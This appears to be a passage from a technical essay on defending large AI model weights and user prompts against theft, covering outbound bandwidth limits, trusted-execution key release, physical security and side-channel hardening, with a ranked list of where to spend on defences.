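A large model takes up terabytes, while the text a service sends its users is very small, so a data centre can restrict outgoing traffic without disturbing the service much. A service that sends 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each needs only 3.2 megabits per second, plus some overhead. The table shows how long it would take to copy out a trillion-weight model at different limits (own arithmetic).

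| Outbound limit | Two bytes per weight | Half a byte per weight | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Under 1 millisecond |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days | Under 1 millisecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | Under 1 millisecond |

A limit on outgoing data can make a stolen key useless outside the data centre, even though the key itself can get out, because the thief also needs the encrypted model files. This works only if every copy of those files is behind the limit. If the owner leaves one in ordinary cloud storage, as the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows, the limit achieves little. Slowing the theft also reduces what a commercial thief gains, since open models may catch up within months.

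The limit on outbound traffic works only if the attacker doesn't control the network, since a dishonest hosting company can raise it. An employee can also carry out two terabytes on a pocket-sized drive, so the data centre has to check what people take with them. The limit doesn't stop distillation either, because distillation uses the answers that the service normally sends.

The limit does nothing on a customer's premises, because the customer can steal the weights by copying them to another server in the same building, and also controls the router and the doors.

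### Where the money does most

Defences that protect prompts must run on every request, because the host can watch every request. The overhead is small once tokenization and embedding are oblivious, and a lapse exposes only the prompts that the host records while it lasts. A single lapse in protecting the weights can expose them permanently, because the owner can't take back a copied model. Most of the effort to protect weights should therefore go into the moments when someone could obtain the key or open the server.

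For a large model in a data centre, I would spend in this order, judging by cost and effect:

1. **Strict key release from a full TEE.** The key management service should accept only listed processors with current firmware and debugging turned off. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. The TEE itself costs a few percent of throughput if the owner configures it well.
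2. **Physical security.** Locked racks and supervised maintenance stop interposers and power probes, which no current setting on the processor does. A large cloud company already pays for much of this.
3. **Free settings.** Ciphertext hiding and branch-free libraries close known channels for the price of checking that they are on.
4. **Outbound limits.** These are cheap where little data needs to leave, and they add a barrier if the first two measures fail.
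5. **Oblivious tokenization and embedding.** Users benefit from these, but they hardly affect the theft of weights.
6. **Masking or randomised weights.** They slow the model several times over to block a channel through which nobody has extracted a large model.

The order of defences changes for a bank's decision tree on a rented server. Branch-free code comes first, because the host can work out the tree from the branches the program takes, without stealing a key. For a small tree, this adds little computation even if the program has to evaluate every node. A tree with 251 nodes and a depth of 17 would need about 125 comparisons instead of at most 17 (own arithmetic, assuming two branches at every comparison).
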